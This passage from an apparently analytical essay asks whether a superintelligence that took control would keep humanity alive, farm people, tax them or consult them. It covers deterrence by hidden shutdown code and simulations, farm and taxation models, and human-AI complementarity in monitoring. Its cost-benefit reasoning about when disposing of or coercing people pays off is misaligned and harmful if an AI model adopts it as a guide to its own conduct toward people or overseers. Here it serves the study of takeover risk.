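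An invented example shows the appeal and the weakness of this argument. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that people will turn out to be worth 1,000 units to the AI, and that keeping them takes resources worth 4 units. The expected benefit is 10, so preservation has a net value of 6. Now suppose the AI could store human DNA, brain scans and libraries using resources worth 0.1, and would keep 90 per cent of the benefit because it could recreate people if it needed them. The archive has a net value of 8.9, so the AI prefers it to living people. Even if no archive would work, the option of using people later loses value as the AI learns more. Once the AI has settled on a plan and is confident that people have no place in it, it gains nothing by keeping that option open.

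The AI might also be cautious because others could punish it. People could have hidden code in it that would disable it if it turned on them, and it might wrongly believe it had found all such code. Other AIs might refuse to trade with a system that killed its makers and took their property. Aliens may exist, may already have received radio signals from Earth, and may judge the AI by how it treated the species that built it.

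The AI might also be in a simulation. If people succeed in building a friendly superintelligence, their descendants may run many simulations of the period when the effort might have failed, out of historical interest or to test how other AIs behave. An AI that seems to be living in that period would then have reason to think it is probably in one of the simulations, and that its treatment of people is a test.

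None of these possibilities needs to be likely. If the AI would gain 4 units by killing people and lose a million if caught, a chance of being caught greater than about 4 in a million is enough to deter it. But reasoning from such small chances is unreliable, because anyone can invent possibilities that point the other way. The simulators may be looking for a ruthless AI, and the aliens may regard people as a threat. The AI therefore has to compare the chance that someone would punish it for killing people with the chance that someone would punish it for sparing them. The first seems larger, if only because people are more likely to simulate AIs than to be indifferent to their own survival in those simulations. But a superintelligence could probably estimate both chances better than people can, and might find evidence that showed which is larger.

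Formal work on learning gives some support to the cautious view. *AIXIjs* describes "dogmatic" priors, which are starting beliefs that a reward-seeking agent never overcomes because acting on them prevents it from gathering evidence against them. An agent that wrongly believes that the neighbouring squares of its grid are traps may never leave its own square and so never discover its mistake. An AI that began by believing that attacking people would be disastrous might likewise never test that belief. The belief would have to be strong from the start and withstand indirect evidence, such as anything the AI found in a thorough search of its own code.

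Caution also gives the AI little reason to treat people well. If it expected a judge to check only whether people had survived, it could keep them alive in misery. It would have a reason to do more only if it expected the judge to care how people lived.

### Slight care and a little sunlight

If a superintelligence cared about people for their own sake, even very slightly, it might preserve them because doing so is cheap. Earth's share of the Sun's output gives an idea of how cheap. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with an area of πr², where r is Earth's radius of about 6,371 kilometres. Sunlight spreads over a sphere with an area of 4πd², where d is Earth's distance from the Sun, about 149.6 million kilometres. The fraction that Earth intercepts is therefore

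πr² / 4πd² = (r/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and still have practically all of the energy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in 2024 that the small amount of energy involved is no reason to expect the AI to leave the gap. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and a stranger who asks a billionaire for $77 will usually not get it. An AI that wants as much energy as possible and places no value on people will take even the last part in two billion, because that still adds a little to its supply. In the earlier sum of payoffs, the small amount of energy lowers R but does not raise W.

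Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, accepts that an AI would not spare humanity merely because doing so took few resources, but he doubts that it would give human survival no weight at all. People have many values, some of them weak, and many would give up a tiny fraction of their wealth to spare a less powerful species. Christiano thinks that AIs could easily end up with a similar slight concern for the creatures that already exist. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also considers slight care plausible, and adds that an AI might spare people as part of a bargain with other powerful agents that value them. Neither regards survival as assured. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent and the chance of one that kills most people at 11 per cent, which implies that most people would survive in about half of the cases where a takeover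 happens.

Sparing humanity would also require an AI to give up more than the sunlight that reaches Earth. At first, the only mines, factories and power stations available to it would be on Earth, so sparing people could slow its expansion into space. Heat from rapidly growing industry might make the planet uninhabitable before much of that industry had moved off it. An AI might also kill people while fighting them for control, when they threatened it more than they would later. An AI that cares only slightly about people is most likely to protect them once it is secure and rich, so something else would have to keep them alive until then.

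The disagreement about W is partly about how to think of an AI's goals. If they are like a random draw from all possible goals, they are very unlikely to include human welfare. If training on human text passes on human values, as Heylighen argues, some weak concern for people is much less surprising. But that concern could be for something slightly different from what people want. An AI that liked cheerful human faces, or human beings of a more convenient type, might be able to satisfy its preference with fewer resources than it would take to let existing people live as they choose. In a similar way, people's fondness for wolves helped to produce dogs as unlike wolves as the pug. Christiano's argument protects people as they are only if the AI gives some weight to those people's own preferences.

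### How present models value human lives

Current AI systems offer some evidence about whether training produces concern for people. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of lives in one country or receiving a sum of money. They calculated which set of values best explained the choices. Larger models chose more consistently, so a single scale of values fit their choices better than those of smaller models.

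The models placed a positive value on human lives but did not value them all equally. The researchers calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. OpenAI presumably did not intend either result.

This is modestly encouraging for the argument about slight care, because the value of human life in the trained models' answers was above zero. The unintended rankings are less reassuring, since they suggest that training can also produce preferences nobody chose, including a preference for the AI over people.

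The method has serious limits. A model that must pick one of two options cannot express indifference, so small or accidental tendencies can look like firm values, and rewording the question may change them. The calculated exchange rates may describe choices that no model faced directly. The choices also have no consequences for the models. A model that ranks human survival highly in a questionnaire might act differently while pursuing a goal over many days, and a superintelligence might revise the values it started with. Such studies can show that a trained system can prefer human life, but not that the preference would last.

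### What would be preserved

"Keeping humanity" could mean leaving billions of people in free societies, maintaining a few thousand under supervision, or storing DNA and records with nobody alive. The last is not preservation as defined here, but it, or something close to it, would satisfy several of the motives for preservation.

An AI that wants information could learn much of what living people would teach it from a complete archive, but not what they would have gone on to do. Wanting to know that too would give it some reason to keep whole societies, because it could not learn how nations trade or go to war from a few supervised villages. An AI that was keeping its options open could settle for an archive or a small breeding population. One that expected aliens or simulators to judge it would need living people, and the number would depend on what it thought the judges wanted. Care for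 people's preferences is the motive that most clearly favours free societies, since most people want to live in one and do not want to die so that someone can recreate the species later.

A small managed population could also serve as insurance. If a solar storm or a design fault disabled the AI's machines, people might be able to repair them, because people would not fail in the same way. To keep these caretakers safe, the AI might condition them to be obedient and happy and control how many children they had. But an unforeseen emergency would call for people who could improvise and break rules, and generations of conditioning might remove those abilities. The AI would probably do better to build several independent sets of machines, sealed off from one another, than to depend on human caretakers, conditioned or not.

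These differences are easy to miss in attractive pictures of preservation, such as Schwitzgebel's superintelligence that regards people as a nature lover regards wild animals. Some nature lovers want to protect every animal, while others accept a cull if it benefits the species.

### Living under a kind master

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that people would be unfree even if the AI preserved free societies and treated everyone well. He begins with AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow objects that people would still be pets even if their owner were kind.

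He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as the absence of domination. On this account, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the other's interests, as the other judges them. Domination depends on what the powerful party could do, so a master who never interferes still dominates. A democratic government interferes constantly but can avoid dominating its citizens, because they can contest its decisions and eventually remove it.

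Sparrow accepts that a friendly AI could be useful if it interfered only after asking people what they wanted, but points out that they could not stop it if it ceased to listen. The literature on superintelligence generally assumes that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. Even an AI that never wanted to harm people would still have the power to, and people would be free only if it were incapable of acting against their interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he warns that an AI with permanently fixed motives might be mistaken about what those interests are.

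He also expects domination to affect daily life. Pettit's "eyeball test" asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People who knew they survived only because an AI allowed it would have a strong incentive to please it, and would struggle to make plans while worrying about how it might react.

One reply is that freedom from domination is only one of the things that make a life good. A secure life with good health, friends and interesting work may be well worth having even if someone has the power to take it away. Small children are entirely in their parents' power, and many have happy childhoods. Many adults already live under governments or employers they cannot effectively challenge, without the compensations a kind superintelligence could provide. They might even be freer under the AI than they are now on the older idea of negative liberty, which requires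 only that nobody actually prevents people from doing what they want.

The comparison with children is imperfect because children grow up, while people under a superintelligence might be dependent forever. But the reply does not need the comparison to be exact. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he insists that they should regard the prospect as a threat rather than a promise. He thinks the loss of freedom is a strong reason to stop research that might lead to a superintelligence. That is compatible with preferring preservation to extinction if someone builds one anyway.

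The same argument applies to partnership. If an AI consulted people, followed their advice and let them refuse, but could stop doing so whenever it liked, it would still dominate them in Pettit's sense. Such a partnership could be pleasant and still leave people permanently disempowered. They would be free within it only if they had some power that the AI could not take away.

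## The case that people would be used for what they produce

An AI that wants something people make can use what they have already recorded, obtain new work from free people, or force people to produce it, perhaps breeding them for the purpose. Recorded work would be just as useful to the AI if everyone were dead, and it could get forced work without leaving anyone free. An AI's demand for what people produce therefore supports a good future for them only if the AI wants new work and does best by getting it from free people.

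### Recorded, bought and forced outputs

AI companies already use people's recorded work on a vast scale. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Whether such use is exploitation depends on whether the people who produced the work can refuse and whether they are harmed. Contributors to Wikipedia permit others to reuse their articles, so a model that learns from them exploits nobody. A novelist whose books a company copies against her wishes cannot refuse and may lose income. This is exploitation, though a mild form, because the company does not dictate how she spends her life. The authors won their settlement because a court had power over the company, and a superintelligence that no court could restrain would have no need to settle.

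Buying new work from people who can stop whenever they like is resource use without exploitation, as in the earlier case of the mathematician who sells proofs. Some philosophers define exploitation differently. Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a deal can exploit someone even if both sides agree and gain, as when a rescuer charges a drowning man his life savings. The definition used here covers many of the same cases because it depends on whether people can refuse. If an AI owned all the farmland and gave people food only in exchange for poems, a poet who refused to write would starve, so her agreement would mean little. Secretly recording people also counts as exploitation, because they cannot refuse something they don't know about.

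Forcing people to work is clearly exploitation. Breeding or altering them to enjoy the work is a harder case, since they might never want to refuse. But people who have been made unable to want anything else lack the power to refuse, even if they enjoy the work.

### The farm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, give the bleakest account of what would follow if an AI wanted what humans produce. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to the hope that an AI with a taste for art, truth or beauty would keep people around to supply it. To avoid words with pleasant associations, they imagine an AI that likes symmetry. One could argue that such an AI would treasure humanity, because human bodies are fairly symmetrical and people make a lot of car wheels.

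Their first objection is that the AI could rearrange the same atoms into things far more symmetrical than people, or into factories that make symmetrical objects faster than people do. They compare the hope to the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in pods to generate heat and electricity, even though much better generators exist.

Suppose, though, that the AI values an odd kind of symmetry that only human beings have. The people now alive are not the most symmetrical ones possible, so the AI would clone the best specimens or engineer better ones. Letting them move around freely would waste space and food, so it would confine them.

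Farmers use chickens for what they produce. People wanted eggs and had no cheaper way to get them, and factory farms kept hens in very unpleasant conditions because that produced the most eggs for the money. Breeders also changed the birds. In a 2014 study, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta raised chickens of a 1957 meat strain and a 2005 strain on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 strain weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the 2005 strain about 4.2. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some modern chickens grow breasts so large that they cannot walk.

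Even if an AI kept people the way farmers keep livestock, the arrangement would be temporary. Companies are trying to make beef without cows, and if they can do it cheaply, there will be far fewer cows. Likewise, an AI that found another source of whatever people supplied would have no more use for the people.

Some people campaign for better treatment of chickens because they care about chickens. Wanting cheap eggs wouldn't lead anyone to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI would keep people alive and well only if it cared about them at least a little.

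The argument is a strong objection to inferring that an AI will treat people well because it wants something they make. Its weakest step is the assumption that the AI can improve its supply by controlling the producers. This is true of eggs, because a farmer can count them and a miserable hen lays almost as well as a happy one. It is much more true of some human outputs than of others.

### What coercion spoils

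An AI that asked a prisoner whether its plan had a flaw would have reason to doubt the answer, because the prisoner might praise the plan out of fear or condemn it out of spite. Sincere praise and affection are even harder to get by force, because part of their value comes from being given freely. Original work is hard to command because the AI does not know what it is missing, which is also part of the case for partnership.

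Research on motivation offers some evidence that the quality of people's work depends on their willingness. In 2014 Christopher Cerasoli and colleagues combined 40 years of studies from schools, workplaces and laboratories, and found that people's interest in a task predicted the quality of their work better than its quantity. The reverse was true of rewards. But all the people compared, willing or less willing, were free, so the studies are weak evidence about captives.

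Captives can do excellent work. In the late 1930s the Soviet secret police imprisoned the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and put him in charge of a design bureau staffed by other prisoners, which produced the Tu-2, one of the better bombers of the Second World War. Sergei Korolev, who later ran the Soviet space programme, worked there too. An aircraft either meets its specifications or doesn't, so the jailers could tell whether the prisoners were doing their best. Nobody can test a moral judgement that way, or a suggestion about which question to study next. Coercion is therefore least useful where a superintelligence cannot check the result.

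Van Belle claims briefly that slavery is probably a "sub-optimal" way for an AI to extract labour from humans, because machines would do physical work more cheaply and reliably, and a superintelligence would not need forced intellectual work. In 1984 the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea took a more qualified view of human slavery, arguing that the threat of pain works well for tasks that mainly need effort, such as gang labour in the fields, but badly for tasks that need care, because frightened and resentful workers are clumsy and may sabotage what they handle. Masters who wanted careful work tended to offer slaves money, privileges and the prospect of freedom.

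Those slaves lived better than field hands, but their masters still owned them. If Fenoaltea is right, an AI that wanted careful or original work would have a reason to reward people, but that alone would not be a reason to free them.

Van Belle's own alternatives to slavery include "happy pills", subtle manipulation, brainwashing and taking advantage of human weaknesses. All of these would get human outputs without open force, but they would also weaken people's power to refuse. Gregory Stock (2026), in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of*, suggests that a superintelligence does not need to enslave people because they already bow to it. People build data centres, write training examples and tell chatbots their secrets without being threatened. This would not be exploitation as long as they could stop, but an AI that could shape what they wanted might ensure that they never tried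 to stop.

An AI that manipulated people into agreeing with it would learn nothing from their agreement. If it wanted candid criticism, it would have to leave some people's opinions alone, though it could still control where they lived and how many children they had.

### Experience as something an AI could not take over

People might also produce something that no AI could make. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) proposes creativity, empathy, ethics, culture and authenticity, and suggests that these might give an AI a reason to cooperate. AI systems already write stories and produce empathetic replies, so the argument for most of this list depends on whether AI versions are good enough. Authenticity is different because it is about where something came from. A perfect forgery of a letter from a friend is still not from the friend.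 An AI that valued human origin for its own sake could not replace what people make with its own work, but that would be a very specific preference, and nobody has explained why an AI would acquire it.

Andréa Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, describes human conscious experience as an "exploitable yet non-appropriable resource", meaning that an AI could benefit from it but could not take it over. She starts from Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black and white room. When Mary first sees a blue sky, she seems to learn something. Morris infers that experience provides a kind of knowledge available only to the person who has the experience. An AI might have its own experiences, but it could not check from outside whether they gave it the same insights as human ones. It would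 therefore not know what it would lose by destroying people, so the cautious policy would be to keep them.

Morris adds that the AI should leave people free, because taking knowledge by force would damage the conditions in which people produce it. She cites psychological work on motivation, but nobody has tested the claim for the kind of knowledge she has in mind.

It is unclear how the AI would benefit from Mary's experience of blue. If it cannot share the experience, it can get from her only what she says and does afterwards, and it can judge for itself whether that is useful. An inaccessible experience that leads to nothing useful does not serve the AI's goals, and if her reports do prove useful, the AI may learn to produce similar ones without her. Jackson himself later gave up the conclusion that Mary learns a new fact.

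The argument somewhat weakens one step of the farm argument. An AI that did not understand what made human experience valuable could not safely breed or alter people to produce more of it, because it might destroy the valuable part without noticing. It would therefore have a reason to keep at least some people unmodified, though not necessarily free, since prisoners also have experiences.

Van Belle also thinks an AI might prize human experience, including people's capacity to love, have their hearts broken and enjoy a sunset. It would care about the quality and intensity of the experiences rather than their number, and Van Belle mentions that it might use virtual reality and biological enhancers to push them beyond present limits. Van Belle means this to be hopeful, but an AI that collected intense experiences might want grief and terror as well as joy, and it would have a motive to alter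 the people who had them, just as breeders have a motive to alter chickens.

### Taxing people instead of stripping them

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that even an AI with no concern for people would hold back from taking everything. His model imagines an AI that wants zinc, which people mine. The AI is so strong that they can neither punish it nor flee. If it takes all the zinc in the first year, it gets a large amount S, but people then lose the incentive to mine much, and it gets only a small amount s in each later year. If it takes a moderate share T every year, people keep working. Let δ be the value the AI places on a unit of zinc next year compared with a unit now. It does better by taxing if

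T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With invented figures of S = 100, T = 30 and s = 5, taxing is better whenever δ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. An AI that expects to last for thousands of years would probably be more patient than that. Thompson calls such an AI a rational autocrat and suggests that it might even limit its own powers, for instance by capping its share, so that people would feel safe enough to produce more.

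He extends the reasoning to slavery. An owner who wanted the greatest output over the long run would provide food, medical care and education wherever the gain in output exceeded the expense. Self-interest would protect people from "gratuitous cruelty", but not from cruelty that is useful to the owner, as the conditions in a factory farm are. Taxation in the model is also exploitation as defined here, since people get nothing in return and cannot refuse.

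The larger problem is that the AI in this model can trade, steal or tax but cannot replace the miners. Suppose δ is 0.9, so that taxing people forever is worth 30/0.1 = 300. If the AI could spend 50 on machines that used the same land and brought in 40 a year, they would be worth 400 − 50 = 350, and it would do better without people. Thompson answers with comparative advantage: even if the AI is better than people at mining, its time may be worth more in other work, so it should leave the mining to them. This works only if mining would take up the AI's own attention. Simple mining machines would need very little of it, while people would still need land, food and breathable air.

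### Whether domestication could leave people better off

Another defence is that being kept like farm animals would not be so terrible. Domestication freed cats from hunting for every meal. People protect bees because bees give them honey and pollinate their crops. If an AI found something useful about humanity, or thought it might later, it could look after people in a similar way, and they might flourish more than they ever did alone.

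Some domesticated animals live well and others badly, and what people want from them explains much of the difference. A cat's owner wants a companion, and a sick or frightened cat is poor company, so the owner's interest largely coincides with the cat's. A hen's owner wants eggs, which a hen can lay even if she is suffering. People would therefore have the most to hope for if an AI wanted their company or candid opinions, and the most to fear if it wanted a product it could measure by weight. A large population is not evidence of welfare, since chickens are the most numerous birds and few people would want to live as they do.

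The comfort that domestication brings may also go to animals very unlike their wild ancestors, as pugs are unlike wolves, and nobody rescued those ancestors from hardship. Breeding people would also mean deciding which of them could have children, and Yudkowsky and Soares remark that even farmers who are fond of their cattle do not let them choose their mates.

Domesticated people who could not leave would be exploited, even though they could have better lives than many people today, as someone with a kind master could. Their comfort would last only while it served the AI's purpose.

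### Model collapse and the need for human data

All these arguments assume that an AI would want new human outputs. The best-known technical reason to think so is model collapse, in which models trained on the outputs of earlier models get steadily worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare things disappear first because a sample often misses them, and the next model then cannot learn about them.

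A bell curve shows the effect in its simplest form. Suppose you draw 100 random numbers from a normal distribution, fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 numbers from the new one, and keep repeating this. Each fitted variance is on average 99/100 of the previous one, because maximum likelihood measures the spread of the numbers around their own average, which is always at least as close to them as the true average is. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of the original. The median is lower, at about 13 per cent, because a few runs in which the variance grows pull up the average.

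The variance shrinks in this example because each round throws away all earlier data, so the example doesn't show that an AI would always need people to supply fresh variety. Suppose instead that the original 100 numbers stay in the pool, each round adds 100 new ones, and each fit uses the whole pool. Round k then multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 0.01/k². After 100 rounds, only about one number in a hundred in the pool is real, but the expected variance is still about 98 per cent of the original, and it never falls much further.

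Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). In linear regression, replacing the data each round makes the error from noise grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulate instead, that error never exceeds about 1.64 (π²/6) times its initial value. Their experiments with language models, images and molecular structures also showed no collapse when they kept the original data. Shumailov and colleagues had seen only minor damage when they kept a tenth of the original data.

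Model collapse therefore gives an AI a reason to keep a good archive of human writing, but not to keep the people who wrote it, unless the AI also wants to know what they would do next.

### Learning without human examples

Games provide a precedent for the last stage of the farm argument, because human games were valuable for training AI and then became unnecessary. DeepMind's original AlphaGo began by studying human games of Go. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from self-play, and in 2017 it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero also learned chess from self-play alone.

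Work in 2025 extended this approach to mathematics and programming. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by rewarding correct answers, without showing it human examples of reasoning. Its score on a set of American competition problems rose from about 16 per cent to 71 per cent. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a model invent and solve its own programming exercises, checking the answers by running the code. The model outperformed comparable models trained on tens of thousands of exercises chosen by people. But both projects started with models already trained on a huge amount of human text.

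Self-play is less reliable without an outside check. R-Zero, another 2025 system, judged its own answers to mathematical questions by majority vote. As its questions got harder over three rounds of training, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent.

Synthetic text has also proved more useful as a supplement to human text than as a replacement for it. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand language models on different mixtures. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached a given level of accuracy in predicting text five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Training only on textbook-style text composed by a model gave much worse results. The rewritten text was based on text by people,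 so the best mixture still depended on their past work.

### What companies still pay people for

Companies now spend heavily on new, specialised human work. Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors and other professionals to write and grade training material, was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day in October 2025, when investors valued it at $10 billion. That month, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had hired over a hundred former investment bankers at $150 an hour to help train its AI to build financial models.

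These prices show that expert judgement was still scarce and valuable to AI developers, particularly in work that computers could not easily check. They are weaker evidence about a superintelligence. The developers sell to human customers, so they need to know what people consider a good contract or a helpful diagnosis, but an AI pursuing its own goals might not care. The bankers were also selling their skill to a buyer that hoped to need fewer bankers afterwards. The leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI will increasingly learn from the results of its own actions, because human data cannot take it far beyond what people already know.

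Demand for human outputs therefore looks strong for present systems but is probably temporary for most kinds of output. It would last longest for judgements that nothing else can check and for information about people themselves, if the AI had some reason to want it. An AI would gain from farming people only after it could overpower them and before it could replace them. That period might be short, but it could be harsh. A new superintelligence would depend on power stations, mines and chip factories that people run, and it would have a strong reason to keep those people at work until it had robots to take over.

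## Whether AI minds could replace human diversity

In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares grant for the sake of argument that a variety of perspectives would help even a superintelligence. They answer that people are not the best source of that variety, because a superintelligence could design AI minds that differed far more than people do and needed much less energy to run.

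People are fairly similar to one another. They belong to one species, have brains with the same basic structure and learn from overlapping cultures. The range of possible minds, however, must include many unlike any human mind.

Defenders of partnership can reply that minds built by one system may share its blind spots. A designer varies only the features it thinks of varying. If a superintelligence hasn't noticed that it relies on an assumption, it may build that assumption into every adviser it makes, or reject advisers that lack it because they seem faulty. People's blind spots have a different origin, and people are competent, unlike most minds assembled at random.

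Instead of designing every detail, the superintelligence could train minds on different data or let them evolve in simulated worlds from random starting points. It would then have to select the competent ones, and its selection method could reintroduce the blind spot. It could avoid this by selecting minds whose predictions came true, but only on subjects where predictions can be clearly checked. People's continued usefulness therefore depends on how much the errors of AI minds overlap and how much less competent people are than those minds.

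### Combining two estimates

The earlier example of weighting a person's guess against an AI's is one case of a general formula, which assumes that neither party tends to guess too high or too low. Let A and H be the standard deviations of the AI's and the person's errors, and let r be the correlation between those errors. If the AI gives the person's estimate a weight of w and its own a weight of 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

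(1 − w)²A² + w²H² + 2w(1 − w)rAH

This is smallest when w = (A² − rAH)/(A² + H² − 2rAH), which gives

smallest variance = A²H²(1 − r²)/(A² + H² − 2rAH)

The AI's variance is A² when it works alone, so adding the person's estimate reduces the variance by a proportion of (A − rH)²/(A² + H² − 2rAH). The table compares invented advisers to an AI with A = 1, and its first two rows show the person from the earlier example.

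| Adviser | Standard deviation of errors | Correlation with the AI's errors | Best weight | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Person | 10 | 0.1 | 0 | None |
| Person | 10 | 0.3 | −0.02 | 4% |
| Second AI | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Second AI | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |

A second AI that makes nearly the same mistakes as the first is five times as useful as a person whose errors are independent of the first AI's but ten times as large. The person would match the second AI only if their errors were no more than about 4.4 times as large as the AI's. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't need to show that AI advisers would be more varied than people, because much less varied advisers could still be more useful by being so much more accurate.

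The negative weight in the third row means that the AI should move slightly away from the person's guess, because someone who makes an exaggerated version of the AI's mistake reveals the direction of that mistake. But the AI would have to know the correlation between their errors well. If it used that weight when the errors were independent, its variance would rise by about 9 per cent. This would also be an odd kind of partnership, since the AI would be studying people's mistakes rather than taking their advice.

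Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, model a person who must decide whether to use an AI's predictions without knowing exactly how good they are. If the person's and the AI's errors are negatively correlated, and the predictions have at least some minimum relation to the truth, the person can find a rule for using them that is sure to help. If the errors are positively correlated, such a rule exists only when the AI is good enough and the person's own judgement is noisy enough. When the AI instead takes advice from a person, the more accurate the AI is, the smaller the correlation needed to remove its guarantee of benefiting. Byun and Wilder also compared human and AI predictions on forecasting and social science questions and found that the errors were positively correlated. Telling the AI to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the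 correlation but did not reliably eliminate it.

### Errors that every AI shares

Adding more AIs brings diminishing returns. If M equally good AIs each have an error variance of 1 and the errors of every pair have a correlation of r, the variance of their average error is r + (1 − r)/M. With a correlation of 0.9, ten AIs reduce the variance to 0.91, and a million reduce it only to about 0.90, because averaging doesn't remove the error they all share.

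A person whose errors are independent of the AIs' can still help. One such person with H = 10 would reduce the remaining variance by a further 1 per cent or so. A very large crowd of such people, whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 with one another, would reduce it by about 4 per cent. These gains are small, but at that point another AI of the same kind would add nothing. The assumption of independence is doubtful, however, if the AIs learned from human writing.

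Averages understate the value of advice that matters only occasionally. Suppose that every available AI is nearly perfect on 999 questions out of a thousand, but all of them make the same enormous mistake on the remaining one, where most people would not. If an AI gave human advice the same weight on every question, that weight would have to be tiny. Asking people about only that one question would remove most of the error, but an AI that could recognise the question would already know roughly what it was missing. It might instead wait for people to object. If people wrongly objected to one in ten of its other answers, it would face about a hundred false alarms for each real one, and listening would be worthwhile only if the harm from the mistake outweighed the effort of a hundred investigations.

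The formula also assumes that someone has already chosen the quantity to estimate. A mathematician who invents a new branch of geometry is raising new questions rather than giving a noisy answer to an old one, so her contribution has no H. The formula doesn't cover disagreements about values either, where there may be no agreed true answer to measure error against. It leaves out the same things for an AI adviser, which could also raise new questions.

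### Teams of people and computers

Chess is the usual precedent for teams of humans and machines. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. The following year he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both men could consult a computer, although he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. They ran three computers and defeated teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov attributed their success to a better process for directing the machines. In 2014 Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that human and computer teams had won 53 games in that year's Freestyle Battle tournament, while programs playing alone had won 42. These totals also depend on how many games each side played.

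Chess programs have since become far stronger. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a person working with a program now plays better than a person alone but worse than the program alone. It is hard to say when human help stopped being an advantage, because few recent events have matched such teams against programs alone, but people seem to have remained useful for years after the best player lost to a machine. The amateurs' main contribution was to compare the programs' suggestions and decide which positions deserved a deeper search, and better programs can do this themselves. Chess favours machines, however, because its rules never change and already define what counts as winning.

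Evidence from other tasks also suggests that teams do poorly when the AI is the stronger member. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from more than a hundred experiments. On average, teams of people and AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Teams outperformed both members when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

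Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The agents collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. Only 171 comparisons support the second figure, because few experiments tested the AI by itself, and the results varied widely. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though other features of those experiments may explain the difference. The three researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

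In most of these experiments, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the decision, so the losses partly reflect people rejecting good advice and accepting bad. A superintelligence would instead be deciding whether to use human advice, and could ignore it when it was unhelpful. The more informative questions in that case are whether people know things the AI doesn't, and whether anyone can tell when they do.

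*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy and errors of people and AI models. The study used 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was lying or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3 per cent of the time. On 12.7 per cent of the questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a referee who always chose the correct answer when either side had it would have scored 78 per cent. People's errors were less correlated with the models' errors (0.41) than Sonnet's were with those of Google's Gemini (0.60), so people were a better source of different judgements than a second leading model.

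Real referees captured almost none of this potential. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, models and confidence measures, and even the best rule for each scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. When they gave people AI help, the share of cases Sonnet got wrong but people got right fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. This suggests that an AI seeking independent advice should ask people for it before showing them its own answer.

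The researchers had chosen tasks on which models scored below 70 per cent, so people had many errors to correct. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers a broader range of tasks, and on most of its datasets the questions that only the AI got right far outnumbered those that only people got right. One exception was a set of tasks called Hidden Agenda, where people and AI disagreed 60 per cent of the time and rarely made the same errors.

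### How similar AI models are to one another

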